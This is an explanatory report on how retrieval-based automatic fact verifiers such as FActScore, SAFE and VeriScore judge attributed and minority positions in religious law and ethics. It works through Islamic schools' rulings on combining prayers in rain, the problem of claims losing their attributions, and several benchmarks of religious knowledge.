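# How retrieval-based fact verifiers judge minority religious and ethical positions

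## How automatic fact verifiers check a text

Automatic fact verifiers are programs that check written statements against evidence. A retrieval-based verifier splits a text, usually one written by a language model, into short claims. It then searches a collection such as English Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim and returns a verdict on whether the evidence supports it. Researchers turned to such systems because chatbots produce long answers that mix correct and invented details, and because human checking is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 to have one short biography checked. Developers use the verdicts to compare models and as rewards in training.

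The designers mostly had biographies, history and popular science in mind, where a claim is usually either right or wrong. But in religious law and ethics, a ruling can be correct in one school of interpretation and incorrect in another, and the sources a verifier searches may contain little about the smaller school. The verifier can then mark a position as unsupported, or even false, although a recognised school holds it.

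ChatGPT receives more than 70 million religion-related requests every week, according to an OpenAI analysis of October 8, 2026, summarised in RELEVANT's *ChatGPT Gets More Than 70 Million Religion Questions a Week*. About 45% of them concerned Islam. Across all religions, about 16 million a week were about practices, holidays and observance, and schools of religious law often differ on practice. Christianity Daily also quotes OpenAI as writing that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth". A verifier that labels rulings comes fairly close to that role, though users rarely see it at work.

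### From text to score

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes three stages: decomposition, retrieval and verification. Dividing these into smaller steps is useful because different things go wrong in each step.

1. Extraction: a language model splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that should each contain one checkable piece of information.
2. Decontextualization: the model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the text around it. "She was born there" becomes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw".
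3. Query: the system turns the claim into a search query, or simply uses the claim as it stands.
4. Retrieval: the search returns passages from the knowledge source, which is the collection the verifier searches.
5. Verdict: a language model acting as judge compares the claim with the passages and picks a label. "Refuted" means that the evidence contradicts the claim. "Unsupported" means only that the evidence does not establish it, whether or not anything contradicts it.
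6. Score: a formula turns the verdicts into one number for the text, and an average over many texts gives a number for the model.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Most later work builds on three designs. The oldest, FActScore, checks biographies against English Wikipedia. Min and colleagues had three AI systems write the lives of 183 people, and human annotators labelled every atomic claim as supported, not-supported or irrelevant. The score of a text is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports:

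f = supported claims / all claims

A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it did not decline to answer. ChatGPT got 58%. (The published percentages add up only if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so an irrelevant claim costs as much as an unsupported one.)

Annotators are instructed, "If the information is not in Wikipedia, click Not-supported." This label therefore covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it does not mention. In the automatic version, a language model replaces the annotator. It receives five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, followed by the claim and "True or False?" It has no third option for when the passages do not mention the matter.

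Min and colleagues state that FActScore assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim carries equal weight, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies because Wikipedia's biographies roughly meet these conditions, and they state that FActScore does not apply to nuanced, open-ended or debatable facts. To test how much Wikipedia's gaps matter, they checked 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for 3 of them elsewhere on the web. This result is reassuring for biographies, but it gives no estimate of how often Wikipedia omits the rulings of a school of law.

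SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search and adds two steps after extraction: one rewrites vague references, the other removes claims that are irrelevant to the question. Its labels, as *DeepFact* (2026) lists them, are supported, not supported and irrelevant. Here irrelevant claims drop out of the count, according to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). SAFE also rewards answers for containing enough facts, through a number K that *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) explains as the count of supported facts that earns full recall. With S for the supported claims and N for all claims that received a verdict:

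precision P = S / N

recall R = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

SAFE labels every relevant claim as either "supported" or "not supported" and has no separate label for claims on which the search finds nothing. Such a claim is labeled "not supported" unless the judge affirms it without evidence.

VeriScore keeps the F1@K formula and Google Search but changes what counts as a claim. Song and colleagues objected that the two earlier systems extract everything, even "3.2 is a number". Their extractor takes only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state, and leaves out opinions, advice and instructions. VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query. The judge receives the title, link and snippet of up to ten results, not the full pages. K is the median number of claims per answer from the tested models in a given domain, for instance 26 for biographies.

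VeriScore's definitions separate supported, contradicted and inconclusive claims. Annotators applied them to 320 claims and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive categories into "unsupported" for all later experiments. Of the 144 annotated claims in the merged category, only 9 had evidence against them. The search results did not settle the other 135, mostly because they did not mention some part of the claim.

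These designs are still the starting point in late 2026. The judges have become much stronger since 2023, but the labels have mostly stayed the same. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) introduces the field through the same three designs, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) also uses VeriScore but drops the recall term, on the grounds that a median is a poor estimate of how many claims an answer should contain. *EAVer* (2026) lets an agent group related claims and skip the search when its confidence is high, but still labels claims as supported or unsupported. *DeepFact* collects three labels from most of the systems it compares, then merges them into two. *LLMpedia* (2026) is an exception, as it reports supported, refuted and insufficient separately and searches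 133 selected websites besides Wikipedia.

### Four schools on praying in the rain

A madhhab is a school of Islamic law with its own authorities and methods of interpretation. Most Sunni Muslims follow one of four: the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i or Hanbali school. A jurist may, however, let people adopt another school's ruling. *Explanation by the Fatwa Committee on the Fatwa Friday Prayer before zawal*, a document from Singapore's Islamic council (MUIS), gives the example of a Shafi'i imam who let people follow the Maliki view on the purity of water.

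Muslims pray five times a day, each time within a set period. The schools of Islamic law differ on whether worshippers may join two neighbouring prayers when heavy rain makes a second trip to the mosque a hardship. In a fatwa on the website of An-Najah National University, the Palestinian mufti Muhammad Ahmad Hussain sets out their positions. Shafi'is allow two pairs, noon with afternoon and sunset with night. Malikis and Hanbalis allow only sunset with night. Hanafis allow neither pair in rain and permit joining only for pilgrims on the Hajj.

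IslamOnline's *combining prayers during rain* agrees on the Shafi'is and Malikis but adds conditions. For the Shafi'is, it must be raining at the start of both the first and second prayers. Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, "dislikes" joining noon and afternoon prayers for rain, which is weaker than a ban. A second fatwa from An-Najah National University also counts some Hanafi scholars on the Shafi'i side. None of this changes the main Shafi'i position, which Haque confirms from within the school in *Combining Prayers Due to Bad Weather in the Shafi’i School*, calling both pairs "permissible (though disliked)".

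Chatbots have gotten this question wrong. An article in the Bengali newspaper Prothom Alo on how accurate a fatwa AI can give describes a master's thesis by Omar Amer, who put 30 questions to models such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. One model answered that joining prayers is valid only on a journey and during *hadana*, a family-law term for the care of children that has nothing to do with prayer. Bard no longer exists, and current models may well do better.

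### One sentence through the pipeline

The right verdict on the sentence "In the Shafi'i school, the noon and afternoon prayers may be combined because of rain" is "supported", but a verifier can miss it through a failure at any step. These papers don't show how often each failure happens with religious texts, because their error counts come from biographies and general web questions.

Extraction can distort or drop a claim before any search begins. FActScore prompts a model to split sentences into ever smaller pieces, which can lose their conditions. In one of the prompt's own examples, a sentence about the back-up pilot for the Gemini 7 mission yields the claim that he "served as the Command Module Pilot for the Gemini 7 mission", without "back-up". The same process could remove "because of rain" from the prayer sentence, or remove "in the Shafi'i school" and leave a claim that most schools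 reject. VeriScore could instead miss the ruling altogether, because its extractor skips opinions and instructions, and "may be combined" looks a little like both. When Song and colleagues ran it on anecdotes from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's conduct, it mostly returned "No verifiable claim". A ruling skipped this way doesn't count for or against the answer.

The example contains no pronoun, so decontextualization should leave it unchanged. In a real answer, after a paragraph comparing the schools, a chatbot is more likely to write "They also allow it for the noon and afternoon prayers", and the rewriting model has to replace "they" with the name of the right school. In most cases, VeriScore gives the model only the question and at most three preceding sentences. If the school is named earlier than that, the model may insert the wrong one, and "Malikis" would turn a correct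 sentence into a false claim. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance check also makes errors, removing claims worth checking.

The verifier then searches for evidence, and spelling alone can make its query miss relevant pages. The noon prayer is "Dhuhr" on An-Najah's site, "Zhuhr" at IslamOnline, "Zuhr" in Haque and "Thuhr" in *The Pre-Conditions of Combining Prayer (Jama’) in Rain*. A query for "noon and afternoon prayers" contains none of these spellings. A modern search engine will often find the pages anyway, but the judge also has to recognize that the terms mean the same thing. Song and colleagues report that a claim about extra locomotives placed along a train was judged unsupported because the relevant result called them "DPUs".

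A verifier can retrieve a ruling only if its knowledge source contains it. FActScore restricts retrieval further by taking passages only from the page of the text's subject, so if that page is the one on the Shafi'i school, FActScore cannot retrieve a ruling from an article on prayer times. A web search may find the right page but return a snippet that omits the relevant lines. An-Najah's fatwa gives the Hanafi view first and the Shafi'i view last, so a short snippet could easily leave out the Shafi'i view. Reading full pages would not resolve every case. When Song and colleagues opened the pages behind the snippets for 15 inconclusive claims, they could confirm only one.

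Suppose the search instead returns Al-Munajjid's fatwa *Joining prayers because of rain*. Asked about both pairs of prayers, he permits joining the sunset and night prayers and calls this the more correct of two scholarly opinions, without naming a school in the opening lines. The fatwa is not evidence of what Shafi'is hold. The judge could still wrongly treat it as a contradiction, or see a conflict between sources and choose "inconclusive", which VeriScore then reports as unsupported. Passages that don't address the claim are aknown problem even with biographies. Among 30 errors of FActScore's ChatGPT-based judge, 70% involved passages with no direct evidence either way, and in another 17% other passages distracted it from the right one.

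When a verifier wrongly marks a correct minority ruling as unsupported, the answer scores lower for stating the ruling than for leaving it out. Suppose an answer makes twelve claims, all correct, but the verifier marks two of them, both Shafi'i rulings, as unsupported. If K is 12, precision and recall are both 10/12, and F1@K is 0.83. Without the two rulings, precision would be 1, recall would still be 10/12, and F1@K would be 0.91.

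A verifier's average score can be accurate even if the claims it wrongly rejects come mostly from one school. On ChatGPT's biographies, one automatic version of FActScore came within 0.4 percentage points of the human score, but its F1 was only 70.5 out of 100 at identifying the individual claims that annotators had marked not-supported. The overall score was close because the claims it wrongly accepted largely offset those it wrongly rejected.

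## What a religious or ethical claim asserts, and what makes a position a minority one

The sentence about praying in the rain has a clearly correct verdict only because it names the Shafi'i school. Without the name, it states a rule on which the schools disagree, and no web page can settle the disagreement the way a birth record settles where Marie Curie was born.

### Four claims that look alike

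Jurists also disagree about whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) gives the positions in a test set based on a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. Muhammad once prayed this way for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, and Malik held that this was a privilege of the Prophet and that the prayer is not prescribed. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that it is prescribed, because anyone who claims a special privilege needs evidence for it.

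A chatbot could write any of four sentences about this, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare normative claim | "The funeral prayer for an absent person is prescribed." | Legal or moral argument, if anything can |
| Claim about a school | "The Shafi'i school holds that it is prescribed." | The works that Shafi'i jurists themselves treat as authoritative |
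| Claim about a majority | "Most scholars hold that it is prescribed." | A count of a stated population at a stated time |
| Claim about a text | "The encyclopedia says that al-Shafi'i considered it prescribed." | The passage itself |

The claims about schools, majorities and texts are ordinary factual claims. They describe people and documents, so a Hanafi, a Shafi'i and an atheist with the same sources should reach the same verdict. The claims about schools and texts are also attributed claims, meaning they attribute a position to a named school, text or thinker. An attributed claim can be true whether or not the position is correct. "Hanafis reject this prayer" and "Shafi'is accept it" are both true, so a verifier that cites a Hanafi page against the Shafi'i claim makes a logical error.

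Factual claims can still be hard to check. Scholars within a school can disagree. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which models contrast Abu Hanifa with his student Abu Yusuf on whether the manager in a profit-sharing partnership may in turn delegate the work. Terms can also differ in meaning between schools. Atif and colleagues note that "wajib" has a specific technical meaning for Hanafis, while other schools use it as an equivalent of "fard", an obligation. A page that contains the right word may therefore support a slightly different claim from the one being checked.

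*PaliBench* (2026), a translation test, pairs 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture with three scholarly English translations each and treats none as definitive, so an English claim about what a discourse says may fit one translation better than another. A text can also record a view without adopting it. *Mathematics of Family Planning in Talmud* (2024) examines a dispute between two ancient rabbinic schools, the Houses of Hillel and Shammai, over how many children fulfil the commandment to have a family. Shammai's followers require two sons, and Hillel's require a son and a daughter. "The Talmud says that two sons are enough" is therefore accurate as a report of one school's view, but misleading if readers take it as the Talmud's ruling.

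### Can a verifier stay neutral about the bare claim?

Philosophers disagree about what a bare normative claim asserts. Moral realists hold that it is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. In a religious version of this view, God's command makes a ruling correct, and jurists try to discover that command. Atif and colleagues cite a tradition that a jurist who errs after a sincere effort still earns a reward. This fits the realist reading, since a jurist can err only if there is a correct answer. But not all classical jurists agreed. Al-Ghazali argued that where no decisive text exists, every qualified jurist is correct.

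That brings him closer to relativism, the view that a moral claim is true or false only relative to some framework, such as a school or a culture. Expressivists think moral claims don't describe anything. In A. J. Ayer's 1936 version, "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval and is neither true nor false. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, let people call moral claims true, but take this as a way of endorsing them.

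Suppose a verifier finds several Shafi'i pages and marks "the funeral prayer for an absent person is prescribed" as supported. A realist can object that the pages only show what some jurists believe. They are evidence for the ruling only if the judge treats Shafi'i jurists as reliable on this point, which a Hanafi disputes. A relativist would say that the verifier has chosen a framework without stating it. On Blackburn's view, marking the claim as supported endorses the prayer. Marking it as refuted would raise corresponding objections.

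Skipping the claim, as VeriScore's extractor tends to do with opinions and instructions, fits Ayer's view well. A realist may dislike seeing a moral truth treated as opinion, but could still accept a verdict that neither affirms nor denies the claim, because "the evidence does not settle this" leaves open whether there is a truth to find. So a verifier can be roughly neutral between the three theories if it withholds judgment on every bare normative claim. Two-label systems cannot do this, because they can only withhold judgment by labeling the claim "unsupported", which lowers the score.

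A verifier that withholds judgment on every religious or ethical claim must also decline to affirm that slavery is wrong. If its designers let it affirm only the moral claims on which nearly everyone agrees, they have made agreement the test, and someone has to decide whose agreement counts.

Presenting a religious ruling as optional also takes a normative position. In *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots advise believers. In one scenario, a new employee's weekly meeting clashed with the Friday congregational prayer. A model called Inkling correctly explained that this prayer is a distinct obligation, but added that only the user could decide whether to defer it. Both judging models marked the answer down. Kadous and colleagues argue that such habits together form "a particular normative tradition that presents itself as neutral". They describe this as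 their reading of failed conversations, not a measured result, but the example shows how an answer can state an obligation correctly and then treat it as not binding.

Attributed claims avoid most of this. Realists, relativists and expressivists can all agree that Shafi'is accept the prayer and that Hanafis don't.

### A minority of whom?

A position is a minority one when the smaller part of a stated population holds it. At least three populations matter here: the adherents of a religion or ethical view, the scholars qualified to judge it, and the pages a search can retrieve, which are all that a verifier has access to.

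Kant argued in a 1797 essay that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Few moral philosophers defend this view today, and many Kantians reject it. But English-language textbooks and encyclopedias discuss it often, so a verifier should easily confirm that Kant held it. The verifier would probably find much less support for the claim that one must not lie to the murderer, since many of the same pages argue that Kant was wrong.

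The Ibadi school of Islam is neither Sunni nor Shi'i. It accounts for well under 1% of Muslims, and its largest community is in Oman. For an Omani family that follows it, an Ibadi ruling on prayer describes the normal way to pray, and the school's own scholars and books support it. If little of that literature is available in English, a verifier may fail to confirm even a carefully attributed claim about the ruling.

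The number of books available to researchers from each school doesn't track its number of followers either. Elmahjub and colleagues drew on 38 legal works from seven schools. Six are Hanbali and five Shafi'i, although Shafi'is, who predominate in Indonesia, far outnumber Hanbalis. Three are from the Zaydi school, a Shi'i school with millions of followers in Yemen. Two are from the Zahiri school, which has hardly any organised following today, and both are by the medieval author Ibn Hazm. Elmahjub and colleagues say that the mix partly reflects which works have been digitised and isn't meant to indicate a school's importance.

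Whether a position is a minority one also depends on what is counted. The four Sunni schools split two against two on the funeral prayer, but the Shafi'i and Hanbali position is very likely the minority one by number of adherents, because the Hanafi school is the largest of the four. "Most scholars" could refer to a count of schools, adherents or individual jurists, and a verifier cannot check the claim without identifying which is meant.

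### Fringe views, superseded rulings and invented ones

A fringe view is one that a tradition's recognised authorities place outside acceptable disagreement, however few or many people hold it. A popular preacher may have more followers than the Ibadi school and still hold fringe views in this sense.

Authorities disagree about whom to recognise. In 2005 an international conference of Muslim scholars in Amman recognised eight schools of law: the four main Sunni schools, two Shi'i schools (Twelver and Zaydi), and the Ibadi and Zahiri schools. IslamicLegalBench covers all of these except the Ibadi. (A table in the paper wrongly counts its seven as four Sunni and three Shi'i, although the Zahiri school is Sunni.) The Amman list is about as broad a statement as a verifier's designers could hope for, but some Muslims would recognise fewer schools.

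Christian churches disagree about which doctrines are essential and which are open to disagreement. Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, tests chatbots with a Protestant scheme that sorts doctrine into three levels: core beliefs, serious disagreements between churches, and matters of individual liberty. An answer can score at most 49 out of 100 if it denies a core creed, 74 if it misrepresents a named tradition, and 84 if it overstates certainty on a matter of liberty. The scheme puts ordination and the sacraments on the middle level, but Chao acknowledges that Catholics and Orthodox treat them as part of what the Church is. The scoring rules therefore change for questions about Catholicism, and penalise answers that present defined dogma as private opinion. This change is sensible, but it works only because the question specifies a tradition.

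A superseded ruling is one that a school once held but has since given up. Al-Shafi'i revised many of his rulings after he moved from Iraq to Egypt, and his school generally follows the later ones. "Al-Shafi'i held X" can therefore be true of his years in Iraq but wrong as a statement of what the school teaches. Jewish law generally follows the House of Hillel, so a ruling of the House of Shammai is well documented but usually not the law. A verifier needs to identify the period a claim is about and consult the school's later jurists.

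Fabricated attributions are the easiest to define, because a reader can expose them by checking the source, without taking a side in religion. Elmahjub and colleagues wrote 51 questions that contain false assumptions. One treats *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'*, a Hanafi work, as a major Maliki one. Another asks for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa set for a valid forward sale, although the source lists six, and Llama 4 Maverick supplied eight. Without worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 3 of the 51 false assumptions and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 41. These models date from 2025, so the numbers may have improved.

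A verifier may be unable to tell an invented ruling from an obscure genuine one, because a search may return nothing for either. A similar problem arose with the 18 false-premise questions in *Dhārā Bench* (Nagendra, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a test of searching classical Indian texts. Experts had to find passages that contradicted the assumption or established the correct fact. Failing to find a passage that supported the assumption was not enough. A verifier held to the same standard would call far fewer attributions false.

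### Three benchmarks of Islamic law

Three recent benchmarks handle legitimate disagreement in different ways. All of them test whether chatbots answer correctly, and the grading model has a reference answer in hand. A verifier has to find its evidence first, so the results say more about how to write fair questions than about how often verifiers err. (IslamicMMLU, a test of knowledge of the Quran, hadith and jurisprudence, bears more on what a judging model already believes.)

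FiqhQA, the test set in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, attaches a school to every question. Atif and colleagues took 120 questions on worship and family matters and gave each one an answer for each of the four Sunni schools, in English and Arabic, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs. The model must answer according to the named school, so its answer to "is the prayer prescribed?" can be checked even though the question has up to four correct answers, depending on the school.

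GPT-4o did best in English, with 46% of its answers fully correct. It scored 56% for the Hanafi school, 49% for the Hanbali, 41% for the Shafi'i and 37% for the Maliki. In Arabic its average fell to 28%, and its scores for the four schools were nearly equal. Atif and colleagues suspect that the English disparity arises because the web contains more Hanafi material. Their table shows almost as large a gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 50% for the Hanafi school and 34% for the Maliki, although they write that it shows no such disparity. Fanar, a model built for Arabic and English, did best on the Shafi'i school in English.

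Web coverage is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The research team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected mistakes they noticed in several entries. If those were mostly Hanafi entries, cleaner reference answers could explain part of the gap. Fanar's results are some evidence against this, since better reference answers should have helped it too.

The grading may also count an answer as only partly correct because it adds relevant information beyond the question. A chatbot that gives the Maliki ruling and then mentions that Shafi'is disagree, as a careful scholar would, could lose credit.

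IslamicLegalBench ties most of its questions to books. One expert read 38 works and extracted 271 question-answer pairs, which the team turned into 718 test items of 13 types. The largest group, 267 items, tests whether the model knows if a named text treats a given concept. Only five items require comparing positions across authorities. The benchmark therefore mostly tests claims about texts, on which there is little disagreement because each question refers to one book.

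GPT-5 scored highest of nine models, at 67.65%. This score is the unweighted average of 13 task scores, not the share of the 718 items answered correctly, so the five comparison questions count as much as the 267 questions about concepts in texts. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 answered three of the five comparison questions correctly instead of one. Those two answers add about 3.1 points to its overall score, more than the 2.2-point gain that the examples appear to bring. The scores for single tasks are more informative. With examples, GPT-5 got 94% on identifying whether a text discusses a concept and 47% on listing the exact conditions of a ruling. Religious law often depends on such conditions, for example that rain must be falling at the start of both prayers.

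Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, take the third route and exclude disputed questions. Their benchmark, IslamicFaithQA, has 3,810 items in Arabic and English, each with a single answer grounded in a text. They note that many Islamic questions have several valid answers across the schools, and leave such questions to future work.

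Searching the Quran helped a good deal. After extra training, Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 30.8% of questions correctly from memory, 38.9% when given verses from a single search, and 48.9% when it could search repeatedly and read verses before answering. The best system, a larger version of Fanar with the same tools, reached 57.3%. The searchable collection held only the Quran, which puts these systems at a disadvantage on questions that depend on hadith or the jurists' own works.

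It is also hard to be sure that a question has only one answer. Inheritance questions make up 26.4% of IslamicFaithQA. If a man dies leaving one daughter and one full brother, Sunni law gives the daughter half and the brother the rest, while Twelver Shi'i law gives the daughter everything. A filter that removed only questions disputed among Sunni schools would keep this one, and the benchmark would then mark the Shi'i answer wrong. The risk is real because at least one of the source datasets, QIAS, consists of Sunni inheritance questions, although Bhatia and colleagues do not measure it.

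### Christian, Hindu, Buddhist and Jewish material

There is much less work on other religions, and most of it does not test rulings by school. Kadous and colleagues provide the best measurement of disagreement. They first wrote 100 Protestant scenarios with one shared guide for the chatbot. On a scale from −1 to +1, average scores ranged from +0.79 for Lutheran scenarios to +0.32 for Methodist ones, so the test was measuring which denomination the guide resembled.

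They then wrote 50 everyday pastoral questions and answered each one seven times, using the authoritative texts of a different Protestant tradition each time. The concrete advice was the same on 78% of the questions and differed only in emphasis on another 6%. On the remaining 16%, the traditions disagreed in substance, mainly about the use of force, oaths, bodily and calendar rules, and money and household matters. The final benchmark scores 36 questions from the agreed group and none from the disputed 16%.

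One family of language models wrote and compared all the answers, so the percentages are rough. They also depend on which questions were chosen, and a list about baptism and ordination would surely have produced more disagreement. Still, the result suggests that a benchmark built on consensus can cover most everyday advice but miss the questions on which a minority tradition needs to be judged fairly.

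Of Chao's 120 scenarios, 35 concern doctrines that divide the churches. Fourteen models averaged 88.7 out of 100 on these without special instructions. That average may be too high, because the judges were language models and, in 92% of a sample, they gave higher scores than a panel told to review from particular denominations' standpoints. The panel was itself a language model playing five roles, so how human clergy would score the answers is still unknown.

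For Hindu traditions, Nagendra and colleagues offer 325 questions over 15 groups of sources, including an ancient law text, the *Apastamba Dharma-sutra*. The dataset tests whether a search finds the right passages but does not sort rulings by school. The top ten results from a standard keyword method contained on average 18% of the relevant passages, partly because some questions have hundreds of them. *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Tools* (2024) builds a question-answering system for Advaita Vedanta, one school of Hindu philosophy, from more than 750 hours of lectures by a single teacher. For Buddhist traditions, *PaliBench* tests translation but not doctrine.

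No benchmark appears to sort Jewish legal rulings by community or authority. FaithfulBench has 48 Jewish scenarios, but it bases them on *Mesillat Yesharim*, an eighteenth-century book on character. A verifier's designers would have to write their own test to see whether the verifier handles disagreements such as the one over rice at Passover, which Ashkenazi custom forbids and many Sephardi communities allow.

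## How splitting a text into claims removes attributions

"According to the Shafi'i school, worshippers may combine the noon and afternoon prayers because of rain" is an attributed claim. Removing "According to the Shafi'i school" leaves an unattributed normative claim with different truth conditions, because a Hanafi can reject it and still accept the original. Attribution loss is the removal of such a phrase at any step between the original text and the claim the verifier checks.

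Dropping the attribution does little harm to many factual claims. "According to NASA, the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away" can lose "According to NASA" because astronomers agree on the distance, which is what readers want to know. The attribution matters more in religious law, where schools disagree. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) gives three positions on praying the five daily prayers in congregation: a communal obligation for Shafi'is, a recommendation for Malikis and an individual obligation for Hanbalis. The benchmark also has 800 questions that deliberately omit the school. All four answers to each are valid, one per school, so the model's choice shows which school it defaults to. An extractor that drops the school's name accidentally gives the LLM judge much the same question.

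### Three ways to lose the school's name

Sometimes the extractor drops the attribution. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, compared their own claim splitter with FActScore's prompt, which turned a test sentence about what people "said they thought" into a stronger statement with no attribution. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, found a similar error in one of their own tests, where a model turned Einstein's recognition that light travels at a constant speed into a plain claim about light. Dropping the attribution does no harm in physics, but the same edit to a jurist's opinion produces a claim that other jurists reject.

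A claim may also lose its attribution because the attribution is in an earlier sentence. Chatbots often compare schools under headings, with bullet points below. A bullet under "Shafi'i school" might read "Heavy rain is a valid reason for combining either pair." It contains no pronoun or other sign that a name is missing. Claimify, the extractor that Metropolitansky and Larson built, looks back only five sentences, and VeriScore only three, while SAFE uses the whole answer when it rewrites a claim. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge that Claimify can struggle with long bullet lists, because the line that introduces the list can fall outside the window. Claimify can take headings as extra context, which would help here.

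Other designs turn the attribution into a separate claim, which leaves the ruling unattributed. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023) deliberately splits a sentence about Obama announcing his resignation into a core statement, "He would resign his Senate seat", and a context statement, "This was what Obama announced". The paper's reason is that the content matters more than the fact that somebody announced it. The system records a link between the two statements, but a verifier that checks each one separately doesn't use it. For a ruling, the context statement would be something like "This is what the Shafi'i school holds", which is useless on its own.

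In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) count a sentence as supported only if all its subclaims are. A correct sentence that attributes a ruling to someone would therefore count as unsupported if the ruling were split off without its attribution and then rejected. Their extractor must identify relations such as attribution before it splits a sentence, and must preserve them, but they don't report how often it preserves attributions.

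### The rain prayers with and without names

Consider this paragraph, which leaves out the finer conditions:

> When it rains, Shafi'is let worshippers combine the noon prayer with the afternoon prayer, and the sunset prayer with the night prayer. Malikis and Hanbalis permit only the sunset and night pair. Hanafis permit neither.

It contains eight rulings, one for each school and pair of prayers. All of them concern rain, so the table leaves that out.

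| With attribution | Without attribution |
|---|---|
| Shafi'is permit combining noon and afternoon. | Combining noon and afternoon is permissible. |
| Shafi'is permit combining sunset and night. | Combining sunset and night is permissible. |
| Malikis do not permit combining noon and afternoon. | Combining noon and afternoon is not permissible. |
| Malikis permit combining sunset and night. | Combining sunset and night is permissible. |
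| Hanbalis do not permit combining noon and afternoon. | Combining noon and afternoon is not permissible. |
| Hanbalis permit combining sunset and night. | Combining sunset and night is permissible. |
| Hanafis do not permit combining noon and afternoon. | Combining noon and afternoon is not permissible. |
| Hanafis do not permit combining sunset and night. | Combining sunset and night is not permissible. |

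The claims on the left are all correct, and a verifier with good evidence should give the paragraph 8 out of 8. The right-hand column has only four different claims, which form two contradictory pairs. The score now depends on what the judge does with disagreement. These are calculations, not measurements:

| What the judge does with the bare claims | Supported, of 8 | Supported, of 4 without duplicates |
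|---|---|---|
| Follows the position of most schools | 6 | 2 |
| Follows Hanafi pages | 4 | 2 |
| Accepts any claim that some page supports | 8 | 4 |
| Withholds judgment on disputed rulings | 0 | 0 |

A judge that sides with the majority of schools rejects only the two rulings that no other school shares, the Shafi'i one on noon and afternoon and the Hanafi one on sunset and night.

The perfect score in the third row is no more reliable. A chatbot could swap the names and write that Hanafis permit both pairs and Shafi'is permit neither. Without attributions, this false paragraph would yield the same eight claims as the correct one, and so receive the same score. Losing attributions can therefore hide errors about a school as well as penalise correct statements about it.

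Removing duplicate claims can lose an attribution even when the extractor keeps every name. Tran and colleagues delete a claim when its similarity score with another reaches 0.92, and they note that two different statements about one person can score about 0.94. "Malikis permit combining sunset and night" and "Hanbalis permit combining sunset and night" differ by one word, so this kind of filter might well delete one of them.

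### Does the missing context change the verdict?

The obvious remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, and most of the research on this concerns people who share a name. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) explain that a claim about Ann Jansson winning a medal at the European Athletics Championships needs more than her name, because a Swedish footballer is also called Ann Jansson. They tested 726 claims from biographies of people with shared names, and counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page. Accuracy was 68.7% for the original atomic claims and between 73.4% and 76.2% after three kinds of rewriting.

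Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, found larger effects on scores. They split biographies written by 12 language models into claims, and FActScore rated an average of 33.0% of the claims as supported, compared with 46.0% after the claims were rewritten with the Molecular Facts method. In a related comparison, adding context changed about 19% of verdicts, mostly from false to true, and nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun with a name. Verdicts therefore depend strongly on context, but these figures don't measure how often the new verdicts are right.

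It is unclear how much of this would help with rulings. The Molecular Facts method asks a model to identify a claim's main subject and whether several things share that name. The subject of "Combining noon and afternoon is permissible" is a practice with one meaning, so the method would probably add nothing, even though the claim is missing the name of the school that holds it. One of Gunjal and Durrett's examples is closer to this case: "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs "In the US" in front, which limits the tax rule much as a school's name would limit a ruling.

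Metropolitansky and Larson argue that asking people whether a claim "stands alone" gives subjective answers. They propose that an omission matters only if it changes the outcome of the fact-check, a test that would apply to any kind of missing context. In their example, John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search may show that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the verifier then labels the claim false.

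The test has three steps:

1. A model writes the fullest version of the claim that the question and surrounding text allow.
2. The system searches for evidence separately for the short and the full version.
3. A judge decides whether each version is supported by its own evidence. If the short version is, the judge also checks whether that evidence supports the full one.

For the rain prayers, the verifier might retrieve a Hanafi page and reject the short version, but retrieve a Shafi'i page and accept the version with "In the Shafi'i school". The omission would then count as harmful under the test.

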